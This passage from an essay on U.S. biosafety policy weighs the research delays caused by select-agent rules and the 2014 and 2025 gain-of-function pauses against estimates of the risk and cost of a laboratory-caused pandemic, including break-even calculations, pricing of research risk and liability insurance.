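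Collaboration with foreign scientists increased on Ebola and decreased on anthrax. The anthrax decrease was in studies that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, the studies the laws restrict least. The laws may have made foreign partners wary of all anthrax research, or the decrease may have another cause.

According to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said some researchers thought the paperwork made their work take twice as long. Lisa Hensley, an Ebola virologist at an Army laboratory, needed about a month to get BSL-4 clearance in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter a BSL-3 laboratory and start training. Hensley's group had waited nine months for a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. The Army adds its own rules to the federal ones, so civilian laboratories may have had shorter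 delays.

Morse also cites surveys of select-agent researchers. In 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent said they had used research money for security upgrades, and more than 20 per cent said the rules affected their collaborations. Yet in a later survey, 93 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents. Most seem to accept regulation but object to how the rules work.

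Some losses may be permanent. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that many curators destroyed their microbe collections rather than register them when the rules came in. Morse replies that nobody knows how many collections had already disappeared for lack of money.

### Researchers who changed subject

The interviews by Berger and colleagues cover the later tightening of the rules in 2012 and 2017. They show what kinds of loss occur but not how often.

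When the SARS virus joined the select-agent list in 2012, many researchers closed their SARS programmes and moved to pathogens not on the list. One of them, who had worked with select agents before, gave up SARS work mainly to avoid the paperwork. Other select-agent researchers switched to weakened or related strains for some experiments, and those results may not hold for the real pathogen. In 2019 a relative of the SARS virus caused COVID-19, and nobody can tell whether the abandoned research would have helped.

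But each closed programme also left one fewer laboratory from which SARS could escape, as it did in Beijing in 2004. A full account of the closures has to include both the lost research and the lower risk.

Other losses did nothing to prevent pandemics because the agent involved, botulinum toxin, cannot spread from person to person. At two universities, 14 of the 20 investigators who used small amounts of the toxin withdrew from their institutions' programmes because of the rules on research that others could misuse. The loss was smaller than it sounds, because these researchers used the toxin as a tool and some looked for substitutes.

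Work that continued went more slowly. One researcher spent 20 to 25 per cent of his time on administration. Graduate degrees that involve select agents take one to two years longer than average. Approval for research open to misuse could take up to five months, and a young scientist can lose a grant or a permanent post because of a delay that long.

The 2017 rule on proving that a pathogen is dead caused some of the longest delays. Testing procedures for killing pathogens cost from about $100,000 for two BSL-2 pathogens to several million dollars for a laboratory with many, and the money came out of research budgets. Nearly a year after the rule took effect, several virus laboratories still had no approved procedure, so their researchers could not take treated samples out of BSL-3 for further experiments. Some delay was worth accepting because the rule targets the mistake most strongly linked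 to outbreaks.

Some veterinary laboratories that had never registered stopped testing for select agents because staff feared penalties for paperwork errors. This could make any outbreak more dangerous, whatever its origin, because fewer laboratories would be able to recognise the first cases.

It is unclear how much of the decline in select-agent research the rules explain. Twenty-seven institutions gave up their registrations in 2015 and 16 in 2016, some because their research interests had changed or the work had moved elsewhere. But universities that hired few or no select-agent researchers kept hiring people to study tuberculosis and other BSL-3 bacteria, so high-containment research in general was not in decline. The rules are a likely cause, although a fall in funding for defence against biological weapons could have had the same effect.

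### The pauses of 2014 and 2025

In 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for the riskiest influenza, SARS and MERS experiments and asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, according to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). When the pause ended in 2017, Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, said that it had halted 21 projects and that the agency had let ten resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. That count excludes proposals that researchers never wrote.

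The 2025 suspensions were broader than those in 2014. By July, the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and a letter from Matthew Memoli, its principal deputy director, listed another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. The NIH made exceptions in 2014, but in June 2025 it told grant holders that it would not consider any.

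There are two accounts of how the NIH chose which projects to pause. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli overruled agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies the experts considered safe. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said it had asked staff at its infectious-disease institute for every project that might meet the definition. It said the staff cut the list to the projects they judged did meet it, and Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

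According to both accounts, the NIH paused some studies that experts had judged not to be dangerous. Pausing them for a few weeks while someone checks the list is defensible, but the July 2026 policy keeps them paused until the new guidance and review body exist. There seems to be no public count of how many have resumed. A project still paused in December 2026 has lost about 17 months, roughly a third of a typical four- or five-year grant.

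Most of the tuberculosis studies looked for genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and others tried to weaken it. A resistant strain could seriously harm an infected lab worker and their family. But resistant tuberculosis already circulates around the world, so an escape would not start a new pandemic, and pausing this work can have reduced pandemic risk very little.

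The possible loss is larger, since tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year. Suppose a new treatment would cut those deaths by 10 per cent, and the pause delays it by one month:

**1.3 million × 0.10 ÷ 12 ≈ 11,000 deaths.**

If there is only a 1 per cent chance that the suspended studies matter this much, the expected loss is still about 110 deaths. The 10 per cent, the one month and the 1 per cent are all invented, but they show why even a small chance of delaying a treatment matters when the disease is common. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* argues in general terms that the suspensions hold back treatments and diagnostic tests and leave the United States more vulnerable to infectious disease.

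### Are the riskiest experiments worth doing?

Tuberculosis research is easy to judge because the disease is already circulating. The ferret experiments are much harder to judge because they created a strain of H5N1 influenza that nobody had found in nature.

Supporters say the main benefits are that health agencies can watch for the mutations that let the virus spread between mammals, and vaccine makers can prepare for the strains most likely to emerge. Collins defended the NIH's funding in The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, arguing that such studies help assess the pandemic potential of new pathogens.

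Critics reply that safer methods give most of the same knowledge. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, researchers had already identified many of the important mutations without making the H5N1 virus itself more contagious. Lipsitch and Galvani listed alternatives, such as studying individual viral proteins and comparing the genes of existing strains, and thought them more likely to lead to practical benefits.

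Identifying many of the mutations still leaves some unidentified. An experiment on one protein cannot show whether a complete virus would spread through the air, and some supporters consider that the question that matters. Proof that a bird virus can adapt to mammals might also persuade a government to stockpile vaccine when indirect evidence would not.

This extra knowledge helps surveillance only if someone samples the right animals and sequences the virus, and the authorities act on the result. A mutation that matters in one strain may have a different effect in another. Vaccine makers usually start from strains found in nature, so they may need fresh samples from farms more than an engineered virus. The critics therefore have the stronger case on practical benefits, although they have not shown that the benefits are zero.

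Experts have disagreed about this for more than a decade. Greene and Casagrande (2022), in *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research*, explain that they disagree because whether research helps patients depends on its results and on economic and political events years later, which experts predict badly. The paper describes two ways to avoid the problem. One is to look for an alternative that is both safer and more useful, as Lipsitch and Galvani did. The other is to set an upper limit on the benefit, since research on a disease cannot prevent more harm than the disease would cause.

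### Looking for pandemic viruses before they spread

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has used the upper-limit argument against attempts to predict which animal viruses will infect people. He argues that the plausible risks of this research would outweigh its benefits even if it prevented every future natural spillover from animals.

*Risk-Benefit Assessment of Pandemic Virus Identification* (Jeyapragasan, 2024), a thesis that Esvelt supervised, quantifies the possible benefits and harms of testing unknown viruses to see whether they could cause a pandemic. Such testing could help governments prevent a particular virus from reaching people, or develop vaccines and drugs in advance. It could also lead to accidents and deliberate misuse. Jeyapragasan modeled these outcomes mathematically and surveyed experts for the inputs that nobody has measured.

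In the model, identifying one pandemic-capable virus could save lives by making natural pandemics less likely or less deadly, but the expected deaths from accidents and misuse were much higher than the expected lives saved. The estimated overall value was strongly negative but very uncertain. Experts disagreed about how likely anyone was to misuse such a virus, and about whether anyone would pay to develop vaccines against a disease that did not yet exist. Jeyapragasan calls the estimates exploratory.

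Since the total includes deliberate misuse, it does not show that accidents alone outweigh the benefits. Suppose a newly found virus has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of starting a natural pandemic, and that early knowledge would reduce the damage by 20 per cent. That knowledge then avoids the equivalent of 0.02 per cent of a pandemic a year. If ten laboratories study the virus, their combined yearly risk of causing a pandemic is 0.1 per cent at Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest rate, five times the benefit. At Gryphon's rate for seasonal influenza it is about 0.006 per cent, less than a third of the benefit. Whether the benefit exceeds the accident risk therefore depends on which published accident estimate is used, and on the chance of a natural pandemic, which is invented for this example.

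American policy has moved in the thesis's direction. In 2025 the NIH cancelled a network of emerging-disease research centres. Kaiser, in *Pandemic vaccine research canned*, suggests that the network was vulnerable partly because one centre was run by the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had worked with researchers in Wuhan. The NIH has since revived the network but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers consider at odds with its mission (SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026)). The ban removes the risk of infection during the hunt and reduces the number of new viruses that will reach laboratories, but the network will not find dangerous viruses in wildlife before they infect people.

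### A six-question test for benefits

Greene and Casagrande turned the upper-limit argument into a test that a reviewer could apply without being an expert. It consists of six yes-or-no questions in a flowchart, which leads to one of five ratings, from "more certain" to "extremely uncertain" benefits. The questions cover three matters:

- whether any variant of the pathogen circulates in people or domestic animals, has done so, or probably soon will
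- whether the particular variants in the study circulate or are likely to evolve naturally
- whether the work is meant to produce a vaccine, drug or other countermeasure, including one for a different disease

A high rating means reviewers should tolerate some risk, while a low one means the work should go ahead only if very little risk remains. The table applies these ideas to three kinds of research. The ratings are illustrations, since Greene and Casagrande did not score these cases.

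| Research | Does the pathogen circulate? | Do the studied variants circulate, or are they likely to evolve? | Probable rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug resistance in tuberculosis strains taken from patients | Yes | Yes | High |
| H5N1 influenza altered to spread between mammals | Yes, in poultry | Disputed | Disputed |
| A bat virus never found in people or domestic animals | No | No | Low |

The test would protect much of the tuberculosis research that the NIH suspended. It also avoids Gronvall's objection to the 2026 policy, because reviewers can answer its questions before the experiment without predicting the result.

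The test works less well for the most disputed research, the H5N1 ferret experiments, because much of their purpose was to find out whether a contagious strain is likely to evolve naturally. It could also undervalue work on threats nobody foresees. Before 2020 it would probably have given a low rating to research on coronaviruses known only from bats, yet the COVID-19 virus descends from bat viruses.

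The rating is also an upper limit, because it assumes the research succeeds completely. A badly designed study of a common disease would still get the top rating, so Greene and Casagrande want reviewers to judge scientific merit, accident risk and misuse risk separately.

They discussed the test with more than a dozen experts, including Kawaoka, who led one of the two ferret studies, and Richard Ebright, a prominent critic of such research. They also suggested a workshop to try the test on invented proposals. The awards suspended in 2025 would be a harder trial of the test, because NIH staff have already sorted them once and their superiors rejected the result.

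## Do the benefits exceed the costs?

Whether a safety rule is worth its compliance costs and the research it delays depends on how much it lowers the yearly chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic and how much harm such a pandemic would do. The chance is very uncertain, but the harm is easier to estimate because recent measurements from COVID-19 are available.

### The harm of one pandemic

The WHO estimates that COVID-19 caused 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. That is 2.7 times the 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported, according to *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues in a World Bank volume. The excess includes people who died because hospitals were overloaded.

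The economic losses were also large. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that by 2024 the world would have produced $13.8 trillion less than forecasters had expected before the pandemic. It adds at least $10 trillion in earnings that pupils will lose over their lifetimes because schools closed.

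To add deaths to these sums, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $130 to remove it, together they would pay $1.3 million to prevent one expected death. Glennerster and her co-authors use $1.3 million as the world average. The same method gives $7.2 million for Americans, because richer people can pay more for safety. Using a single world figure avoids valuing an American death at more than five times an average one.

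At $1.3 million each, 14.8 million deaths come to about $19 trillion. With lost output and schooling, the harm of COVID-19 was roughly

**$19 trillion + $14 trillion + $10 trillion = $43 trillion.**

A laboratory-caused pandemic could be much milder. The influenza of 1977 killed about 700,000 people, a loss of $0.9 trillion at the same value per life. Glennerster and colleagues fitted a line relating death rates to lost output in five epidemics. For 700,000 deaths in one year, the line gives a loss of about $0.7 trillion, and lost schooling in the same proportion as in COVID-19 adds $0.5 trillion. The total is about $2 trillion. The line is a rough guide. For COVID-19 it predicts a yearly loss of 1.2 per cent of world output, but the actual loss was 3.6 per cent.

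If four out of five laboratory-caused pandemics resembled 1977 and the fifth resembled COVID-19, the average harm would be

**0.8 × $2 trillion + 0.2 × $43 trillion ≈ $10 trillion.**

The one severe case accounts for 84 per cent of that average. The calculations below use an illustrative $10 trillion, which may be too low for an altered influenza strain. Klotz's assumption of 23 million deaths gives $30 trillion before counting economic losses. Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper limit of 1.6 billion deaths gives about $2,000 trillion, or more than 20 years of world output. That figure means little, because the value of a statistical life is derived from small changes in risk and nobody could pay such a sum.

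### Average losses from all pandemics

In estimates for pandemics of every origin, the most severe events also cause most of the deaths. Madhav and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year, with outbreaks of pandemic influenza and new coronaviruses. About half of the simulated outbreaks killed an average of 120 people. Only 1.4 per cent killed more than 50 million people, but these accounted for 68 per cent of all deaths. Simulated deaths averaged 2.5 million a year, although most years had few or none.

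Glennerster's team estimated how much epidemics vary in size from records since 1600, and how often they now occur from the last 20 years of those records. They put the average loss at $712 billion a year, 73 per cent of it from deaths. In that figure, future losses, which grow as incomes rise, are spread evenly over time. At today's incomes the average loss is about $430 billion a year.

The published estimates range from $356 billion to $2.1 trillion. The top of the range comes from using a discount rate of 2 per cent a year instead of 4, which gives more weight to future losses, not from assuming worse pandemics. The main estimate caps pandemic severity at 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year, the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza. Removing that cap doubles the average loss to $1.5 trillion.

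Madhav's and Glennerster's teams disagree about deaths more than their headline figures suggest. Glennerster's estimate implies about 240,000 deaths a year, a tenth of Madhav's. Madhav's group puts the yearly probability of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 per cent, and Glennerster's group puts it at about 1 per cent. But the 1 per cent figure assumes a death rate equivalent to about 7.5 million deaths over three years. Glennerster's article also lists 21.3 million deaths for COVID-19, and its formula gives a yearly probability of only about 0.5 per cent for a toll that high.

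History fits the lower estimate slightly better. Madhav's model gives a 4.2 per cent yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic with at least ten million deaths, which implies about three from 1950 to 2024. Only one occurred, COVID-19. Under the model, 18 per cent of 75-year periods would have one or none, so the record does not rule the model out.

Madhav's model leaves out laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, so the risk from research adds to its estimate of 2 to 3 per cent a year. Scaling up Gryphon's figures gives a worldwide accident risk of 0.008 to 0.4 per cent a year, which would raise the total by between 0.3 and 15 per cent. Laboratory rules can reduce only this added risk. Comparing the cost of licensing with the whole $712 billion would overstate the benefit, because it would count natural pandemics that no laboratory rule could prevent.

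### The break-even reduction

A rule pays for itself if the yearly harm it prevents is at least as large as its yearly cost. The harm it prevents is the cut in yearly probability multiplied by the harm of one pandemic. The smallest cut that justifies the cost is therefore

**break-even reduction = yearly cost ÷ harm of one pandemic.**

For an illustrative programme that costs $500 million a year and an illustrative harm of $10 trillion, this is

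**$500 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points a year.**

To cover its costs, the programme has to remove only about 1 per cent of the world's risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic if that risk is 0.4 per cent a year, but more than 60 per cent if it is 0.008 per cent a year. No single country's rules could achieve the larger reduction.

At $10 trillion per pandemic, the world's expected harm from laboratory accidents is $40 billion a year at the higher risk and $800 million a year at the lower. If the United States accounts for a quarter of the risk, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie guessed, its share is $10 billion or $200 million a year, which is the most an American programme could save by preventing accidents at home. At the lower risk, a $500 million programme would cost more than it saved even if it ended every accident in the country.

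The result also depends on the assumed harm. If every laboratory-caused pandemic were as bad as COVID-19, the $500 million programme would break even at the lower risk by removing 15 per cent of the world's risk. That equals 58 per cent of America's risk, slightly less than the 65 per cent cut in the earlier illustration combining better procedures with testing. If every one were as mild as the 1977 flu pandemic, the programme could not break even, because it would need to remove more than three times the whole risk.

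The measures with known or calculable costs are much cheaper than $500 million. The table uses the same $10 trillion, and its last two columns give the share of the world's risk that each measure has to remove.

| American measure | Yearly cost | Break-even reduction, percentage points a year | Share of a 0.4% world risk | Share of a 0.008% world risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing workers at 14 influenza institutions | $1.6 million | 0.000016 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
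| Testing workers at 100 influenza and coronavirus laboratories | $12 million | 0.00012 | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| Second round of select-agent inspections | $14 million | 0.00014 | 0.04% | 1.8% |
| Permanent review board | $29 million | 0.00029 | 0.07% | 3.6% |
| Select agent program in 2024 prices | $35 million | 0.00035 | 0.09% | 4.4% |
| Select-agent oversight of every BSL-3 laboratory | $250 million | 0.0025 | 0.6% | 31% |
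| Illustrative programme | $500 million | 0.005 | 1.3% | 63% |

The case for routine testing is the strongest. If testing halves the risk from the 100 laboratories, roughly as in Cohen's simulations, and these laboratories account for most of the American risk, then $12 million of testing prevents $100 million of expected harm a year at the lower risk and $5 billion at the higher.

The benefits and costs of extra inspections are closer. At the lower risk, inspections must cut the American risk by 7 per cent to break even. The studies of ordinary workplaces found 4 to 25 per cent fewer injuries after inspections, but a second round of visits would probably achieve less than the first. Extending the select-agent system to every BSL-3 laboratory would cost more than the whole American share of the harm at the lower risk. Much of that money would go to laboratories that handle pathogens, such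 as tuberculosis, that could not start a new pandemic. A regulator could therefore reduce the risk nearly as much by covering only the laboratories that hold potential pandemic pathogens.

These costs leave out most of what laboratories spend on compliance. Tripling them would triple the break-even reduction, but at the higher risk every measure in the table would still need to remove less than 4 per cent of the world's risk. Lost research could matter more. In the invented example of a tuberculosis treatment delayed for one month, the expected loss was about 110 deaths, or $140 million at the world value, which is more than ten times the yearly cost of testing at 100 laboratories. Measures that let research continue, such as testing, therefore pass the break-even test much more safely than a broad suspension.

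A government that counted only its own citizens would find a similar result. The WHO estimates that the United States had about 28 excess deaths per 10,000 people in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 950,000. At the American value of $7.2 million per life, those deaths come to about $7 trillion. The American share of the world's lost output, taken as a quarter to roughly match its share of the economy, adds more than $3 trillion. A pandemic like COVID-19 would cost the United States alone about $10 trillion. Smaller countries have less reason to act, because most of the benefit of their rules would go to foreigners.

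### Putting a price on the risk

The break-even calculation applies to a programme as a whole, but a funder choosing between two grant proposals needs to know how much risk each project adds. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed that an independent assessor estimate the expected damage of each potentially catastrophic project and that the project's budget include this sum. A journal article, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), developed the idea.

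Gryphon's study put numbers on the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words, so funders cannot subtract one from the other. But they already compare projects with vague benefits and definite costs when they award grants. If a project's cost included the price of its risk, scientists could go on judging scientific merit, and a dangerous project would have to be better than a safe one to win the same money. At present, the public bears the risk, and the project's budget does not include its price.

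Neither publication gives a price for any project, but the accident estimates can be used to calculate one. The price of a laboratory-year is the chance that it causes a pandemic multiplied by the harm, which the table again takes to be $10 trillion. The last column gives the price if liability were capped at $10 billion, a limit discussed below.

| Accident estimate | Laboratory-years per pandemic | Price per laboratory-year | Price with a $10 billion limit |
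|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1,000–10,000 | $1–10 billion | $1–10 million |
| Klotz, 2019 | 2,700 | $3.7 billion | $3.7 million |
| Gryphon's draft, seasonal influenza | 170,000 | $59 million | $59,000 |
| Gryphon's draft, SARS-level precautions | 5 million | $2 million | $2,000 |
| Fouchier | More than 33 billion | Less than $300 | Less than $1 |

No funder would pay the price implied by Klotz's estimate, so the proposal would work like a ban. If Fouchier's estimate is right, the price would be negligible. The proposal therefore doesn't settle the dispute over the ferret experiments, but it does clarify what each side has to believe. Even if the altered strains spread no better than seasonal influenza does in Gryphon's model, Klotz's infection rate gives a price of about $100 million per laboratory-year. Supporters of the experiments would have to argue either that the work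 is worth that much or that special precautions cut the risk far below Klotz's figure.

A price on risk also shows which precautions are worth buying. Testing workers twice a week costs about $117,000 per laboratory-year. If testing halves the risk, it saves a laboratory $30 million a year at Gryphon's price for seasonal influenza and $1 million at the price for SARS-level precautions, but only about $150 at Fouchier's price.

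#### A commissioned charge

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to set the price. Under one, a government body commissions a risk assessment for each type of work, converts expected deaths into money and charges the laboratory. This method can also cover deliberate misuse, where nobody may ever find out whose research the attacker used. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose giving the money to the agencies that would have to deal with a disaster, such as public health agencies.

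The charge would be hard to set accurately. Gryphon's staff had little faith in their own absolute estimates, and a government assessor would have no financial reason to do better. Researchers and their critics would both lobby over a figure that could reasonably be $2 million or $4 billion. The 2016 paper also leaves open who should receive the money, which matters because one country would collect the charge while every country bears the risk.

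The Oxford group does not want the charge to shrink research as a whole, so it would raise the life sciences budget to match. At Klotz's price, fully compensating his 14 institutions would cost about $52 billion a year, more than the entire NIH budget. In practice the funder would drop those projects and spend the money on others, which is the proposal's aim, but the government would first have to decide whether to provide the money.

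#### Compulsory insurance

The other method would make a laboratory liable for any accident, even without negligence, and require it to buy insurance. Farquhar and colleagues cite the Pirbright leak, where nobody could show that one particular party had been negligent, so the government and farmers bore the costs. Insurance has to be compulsory because a university that caused a pandemic could never pay the damages. Its liability ends at bankruptcy, so it has too little reason to prevent accidents whose damages would exceed what it could pay.

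Insurers would have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately, since they would lose money if they set premiums too low and customers if they set them too high. They could offer discounts for precautions that work, which might pay for the missing research on biosafety. They already insure against terrorism, cyberattacks and injuries in clinical trials, where data are also poor.

In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, the political scientist Roger Pielke proposes that governments agree, perhaps in a pandemic treaty, to allow risky pandemic research only if private insurers will cover it. He expects some research to prove uninsurable and thinks such work should be a leading candidate for very strict regulation or a ban. He acknowledges that some countries would ignore the agreement, that it would not cover military laboratories, and that most people able to assess the risk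 belong to the community that would pay for the insurance.

#### Can insurers price or pay for a pandemic?

Insurers could not cover the cost of a pandemic. Pielke calculates that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, held $638 billion of capital in 2022, about 4 per cent of the estimated $16 trillion economic cost of COVID-19. Reinsurance leaders in London told him they could insure gain-of-function research, but only up to the size of loss that would threaten their own survival.

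Pielke and the Oxford group therefore both accept a cap on liability. The Oxford group cites American nuclear power, which private insurers were unwilling to cover fully before the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The law now requires operators to jointly cover more than $10 billion of damage beyond their individual insurance. They do not have to set the money aside in advance, so the whole industry could face a bill it cannot pay. The Oxford group suggests raising the cap more safely with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

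Insurance capped at $10 billion would cover one-thousandth of the harm from a $10 trillion pandemic, so the premium would also fall to one-thousandth of the full price. This would weaken the incentive to reduce risk most where the risk is moderate. At Klotz's estimate, the capped premium is still $3.7 million, so a laboratory would save money by paying $117,000 for tests that halved it. At Gryphon's estimate for seasonal influenza, the premium is $59,000. The same tests would then save the laboratory less than $30,000, so it would not buy them, even though they would prevent $30 million of expected harm. Capped insurance therefore cannot replace a rule that requires testing.

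The insurance would also be hard to price. Only a few dozen institutions might need it, and a company could spend more on modelling the risk than it would earn. The Oxford group suggests that governments subsidise the models. An insurer would have the same data as everyone else, four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. It would probably add a large margin for uncertainty, so premiums would reflect the shortage of data as well as the danger. For the same reason, an insurer's refusal is weak evidence that research is too dangerous. Governments allowed nuclear power even though insurers avoided it.

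Insurance could also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents if each report raised their premiums. The Oxford group proposes either forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report or having government assessors ignore recent accidents. Either rule would protect reporting, but premiums would no longer reflect the most direct evidence of which laboratories are careless. Insurers could rely instead on independent checks of equipment and procedures.

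The proposal would be most useful for comparing projects. Even if assessors got the level of risk wrong by a factor of 100, they might still rank two projects correctly, and a funder could then choose the safer of two equally promising ones. To limit the paperwork, the 2016 paper proposes starting with only the research that the 2014 funding pause covered, and the 2017 article would allow one price for each broad category of work.

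### Published cost-effectiveness estimates

There are few published estimates of what it costs to save a life by reducing this kind of risk, and none of them directly evaluates licensing or inspection.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie examined a programme that would bring every country's health systems up to international standards, at a cost of about $250 billion over a century. One of their models uses the risk of a research-related pandemic, doubled to include misuse. They assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in human extinction, that the programme would cut that danger by 1 per cent, and that extinction would eliminate 10 million billion years of future life. On these assumptions, the programme would cost between $31 and $1,600 per year of life saved, far below the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for medical treatment.

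The 1 in 10,000 is a guess that they call somewhat arbitrary. The 1 per cent is also an assumption, and the number of future life-years is based on the assumption that ten billion people will live for another 1.6 million years. When they discount future benefits by 5 per cent a year, the cost rises to between $330,000 and $16 million per life-year. They conclude that on this model ordinary health care would be a better purchase.

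The extinction scenario is not needed to test the programme, however. Their own risk range implies 0.016 to 0.8 research-related pandemics per century. They cite Gryphon's range of 4 to 80 million deaths for an influenza escape, and a World Bank estimate that the programme would prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. If each death costs 50 years of life, as they assume elsewhere, the programme costs

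**$250 billion ÷ (0.8 × 80 million × 0.2 × 50) ≈ $390 per life-year**

at the upper end, and $390,000 at the lower. Fifty years is too many for a disease like COVID-19, which mostly killed older people, and 12 years would make these costs about four times as high. The same programme would also prevent natural pandemics. With Madhav's 2.5 million deaths a year, it would cost about $100 per life-year even if it had no effect at all on accidents. The case for better health systems therefore hardly depends on laboratories, and it says little about whether to regulate them.

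Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for new charities and trains people to start them, has an estimate closer to the subject. *CE* (Thompson 2023), the group's announcement of its 2023 ideas, recommends a charity that would persuade academics and funders to restrict dual-use research. It estimates that such a charity, if successful, could save a million lives over 50 years, "with extremely high uncertainty".

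That result depends on the assumption that dual-use research will cause an average of about 1.5 million deaths a year through accidents and misuse combined. This is more than half of Madhav's figure for all natural respiratory pandemics and six times the figure implied by Glennerster's estimate. It is equivalent to an event that kills 80 million people about every 53 years. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the yearly probability of an engineered pathogen that deadly at 0.06 to 0.35 per cent, or one every 290 to 1,700 years.

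Preventing a million of the 75 million expected deaths means removing 1.3 per cent of the risk. With the same 1.3 per cent reduction and the forecasters' probabilities, the charity would save 32,000 to 190,000 lives. If accidents were the only danger, with a risk of 0.008 per cent a year and 14.8 million deaths each time, it would save about 800. If it spent $10 million over its lifetime, which is a guess, it would save a life for about $50 at 190,000 lives, or $12,500 at 800. The same announcement gives an estimate of $1,726 per life saved for a charity treating syphilis in pregnancy. Whether the pandemic charity is the better choice therefore depends on an input that nobody can check.

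No one has measured the 1.3 per cent either. The group based its view of what such a charity could achieve on a dozen case studies of earlier efforts to make research safer, in fields from animal testing to human cloning. Its calculation does allow for researchers who move to places where the new guidelines don't apply.

Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of epidemic/pandemic preparedness*, is more sceptical about spending on pandemics. He estimates that preparedness in general saves a year of healthy life for about $420, and that the charities GiveWell recommends are 4.12 times as cost-effective. This is a good reason for a donor to consider malaria nets first. It is a weaker objection to government spending, because rich countries' health services pay far more than $420 for a healthy year.

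The same money could be spent on vaccine factories instead. Glennerster's team estimates that spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards would let the world vaccinate 70 per cent of its population within six months of a new virus appearing, for a net gain of more than $500 billion. The factories would protect people whatever the origin of the pandemic. They would also shorten a laboratory-caused pandemic and reduce its harm, so laboratory rules would have to cut the risk by more to break even. If the harm were $5 trillion instead of $10 trillion, every break-even figure in the table of measures would double.

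### Should such small probabilities drive spending?

Critics object to the method as well as the inputs. They argue that if a large enough disaster can make up for any improbability, a calculation can justify spending on almost anything, and funding will go to whoever imagines the worst disaster. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 10 million billion life-years at stake, for example, even a one-in-a-billion risk would look worth reducing.

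Nobody can verify these probabilities, or any fall in them, within a lifetime. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Preventing pandemic risks from dual-use research* acknowledges that the work may have few visible results even when it succeeds, so a successful charity could look the same as a failed one. This troubled the organisation's own staff. In a later post, a staff member writing as weeatquince (2023), in *CE*, explains that they tend to distrust risk estimates based on speculation about future technology, and doubt that any organisation will succeed without a clear way to measure its effect.

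Other critics think official estimates of pandemic risk are too high. Researchers at the University of Leeds argue in REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024) that international agencies have significantly misrepresented the risk, partly by ignoring a century of progress in medicine and in detecting outbreaks. Better detection makes outbreaks seem more frequent even if they are not. The comparison with the past 75 years gives this criticism some support, at least against Madhav's model. The criticism is weaker against Glennerster's lower estimate, which uses only the last 20 years to judge how often epidemics occur. Despite medical progress, COVID-19 killed 14.8 million people in two years.

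The objection about tiny probabilities is strongest against calculations whose result depends on human extinction. It is much weaker against a harm of $10 trillion, which is less than a quarter of what COVID-19 cost. The probabilities are also not especially tiny. A risk of 0.4 per cent a year adds up to a one in three chance over a century. Even 0.008 per cent a year is one event in 12,500 years, and the Dutch government has long built some of its sea defences to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years.

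Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that uncertainty about a small risk is no comfort, because someone unsure of a very low estimate has to allow for the chance that a higher one is right. Suppose a government is 90 per cent confident that the world's risk is 0.008 per cent a year and gives a 10 per cent chance to 0.4 per cent. Its overall estimate is

**0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.047 per cent a year,**

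six times the figure it thinks most likely. The same reasoning shows how much doubt is enough to justify the illustrative $500 million programme. If the programme cut the American risk by 65 per cent, and so the world's by 16 per cent, it would break even at a world risk of 0.031 per cent. A government would reach that overall estimate if it gave the higher figure only a 6 per cent chance of being right. For testing at 100 laboratories it would not need to give the higher figure any weight at all.

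This reply holds only if the measure works, and people can be as wrong about that as about the risk. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Global health security and elusive economic lens* describes the related difficulty of putting a value on a disaster that did not happen. Governments can get around part of the problem by judging laboratory rules on outcomes common enough to measure, such as spills, failures to kill a pathogen before moving it, and delays between a worker's first symptom and a test. A measure that changes none of these within a few years has probably not reduced the chance of a pandemic either, however large the harm assumed in the calculation that justified it.
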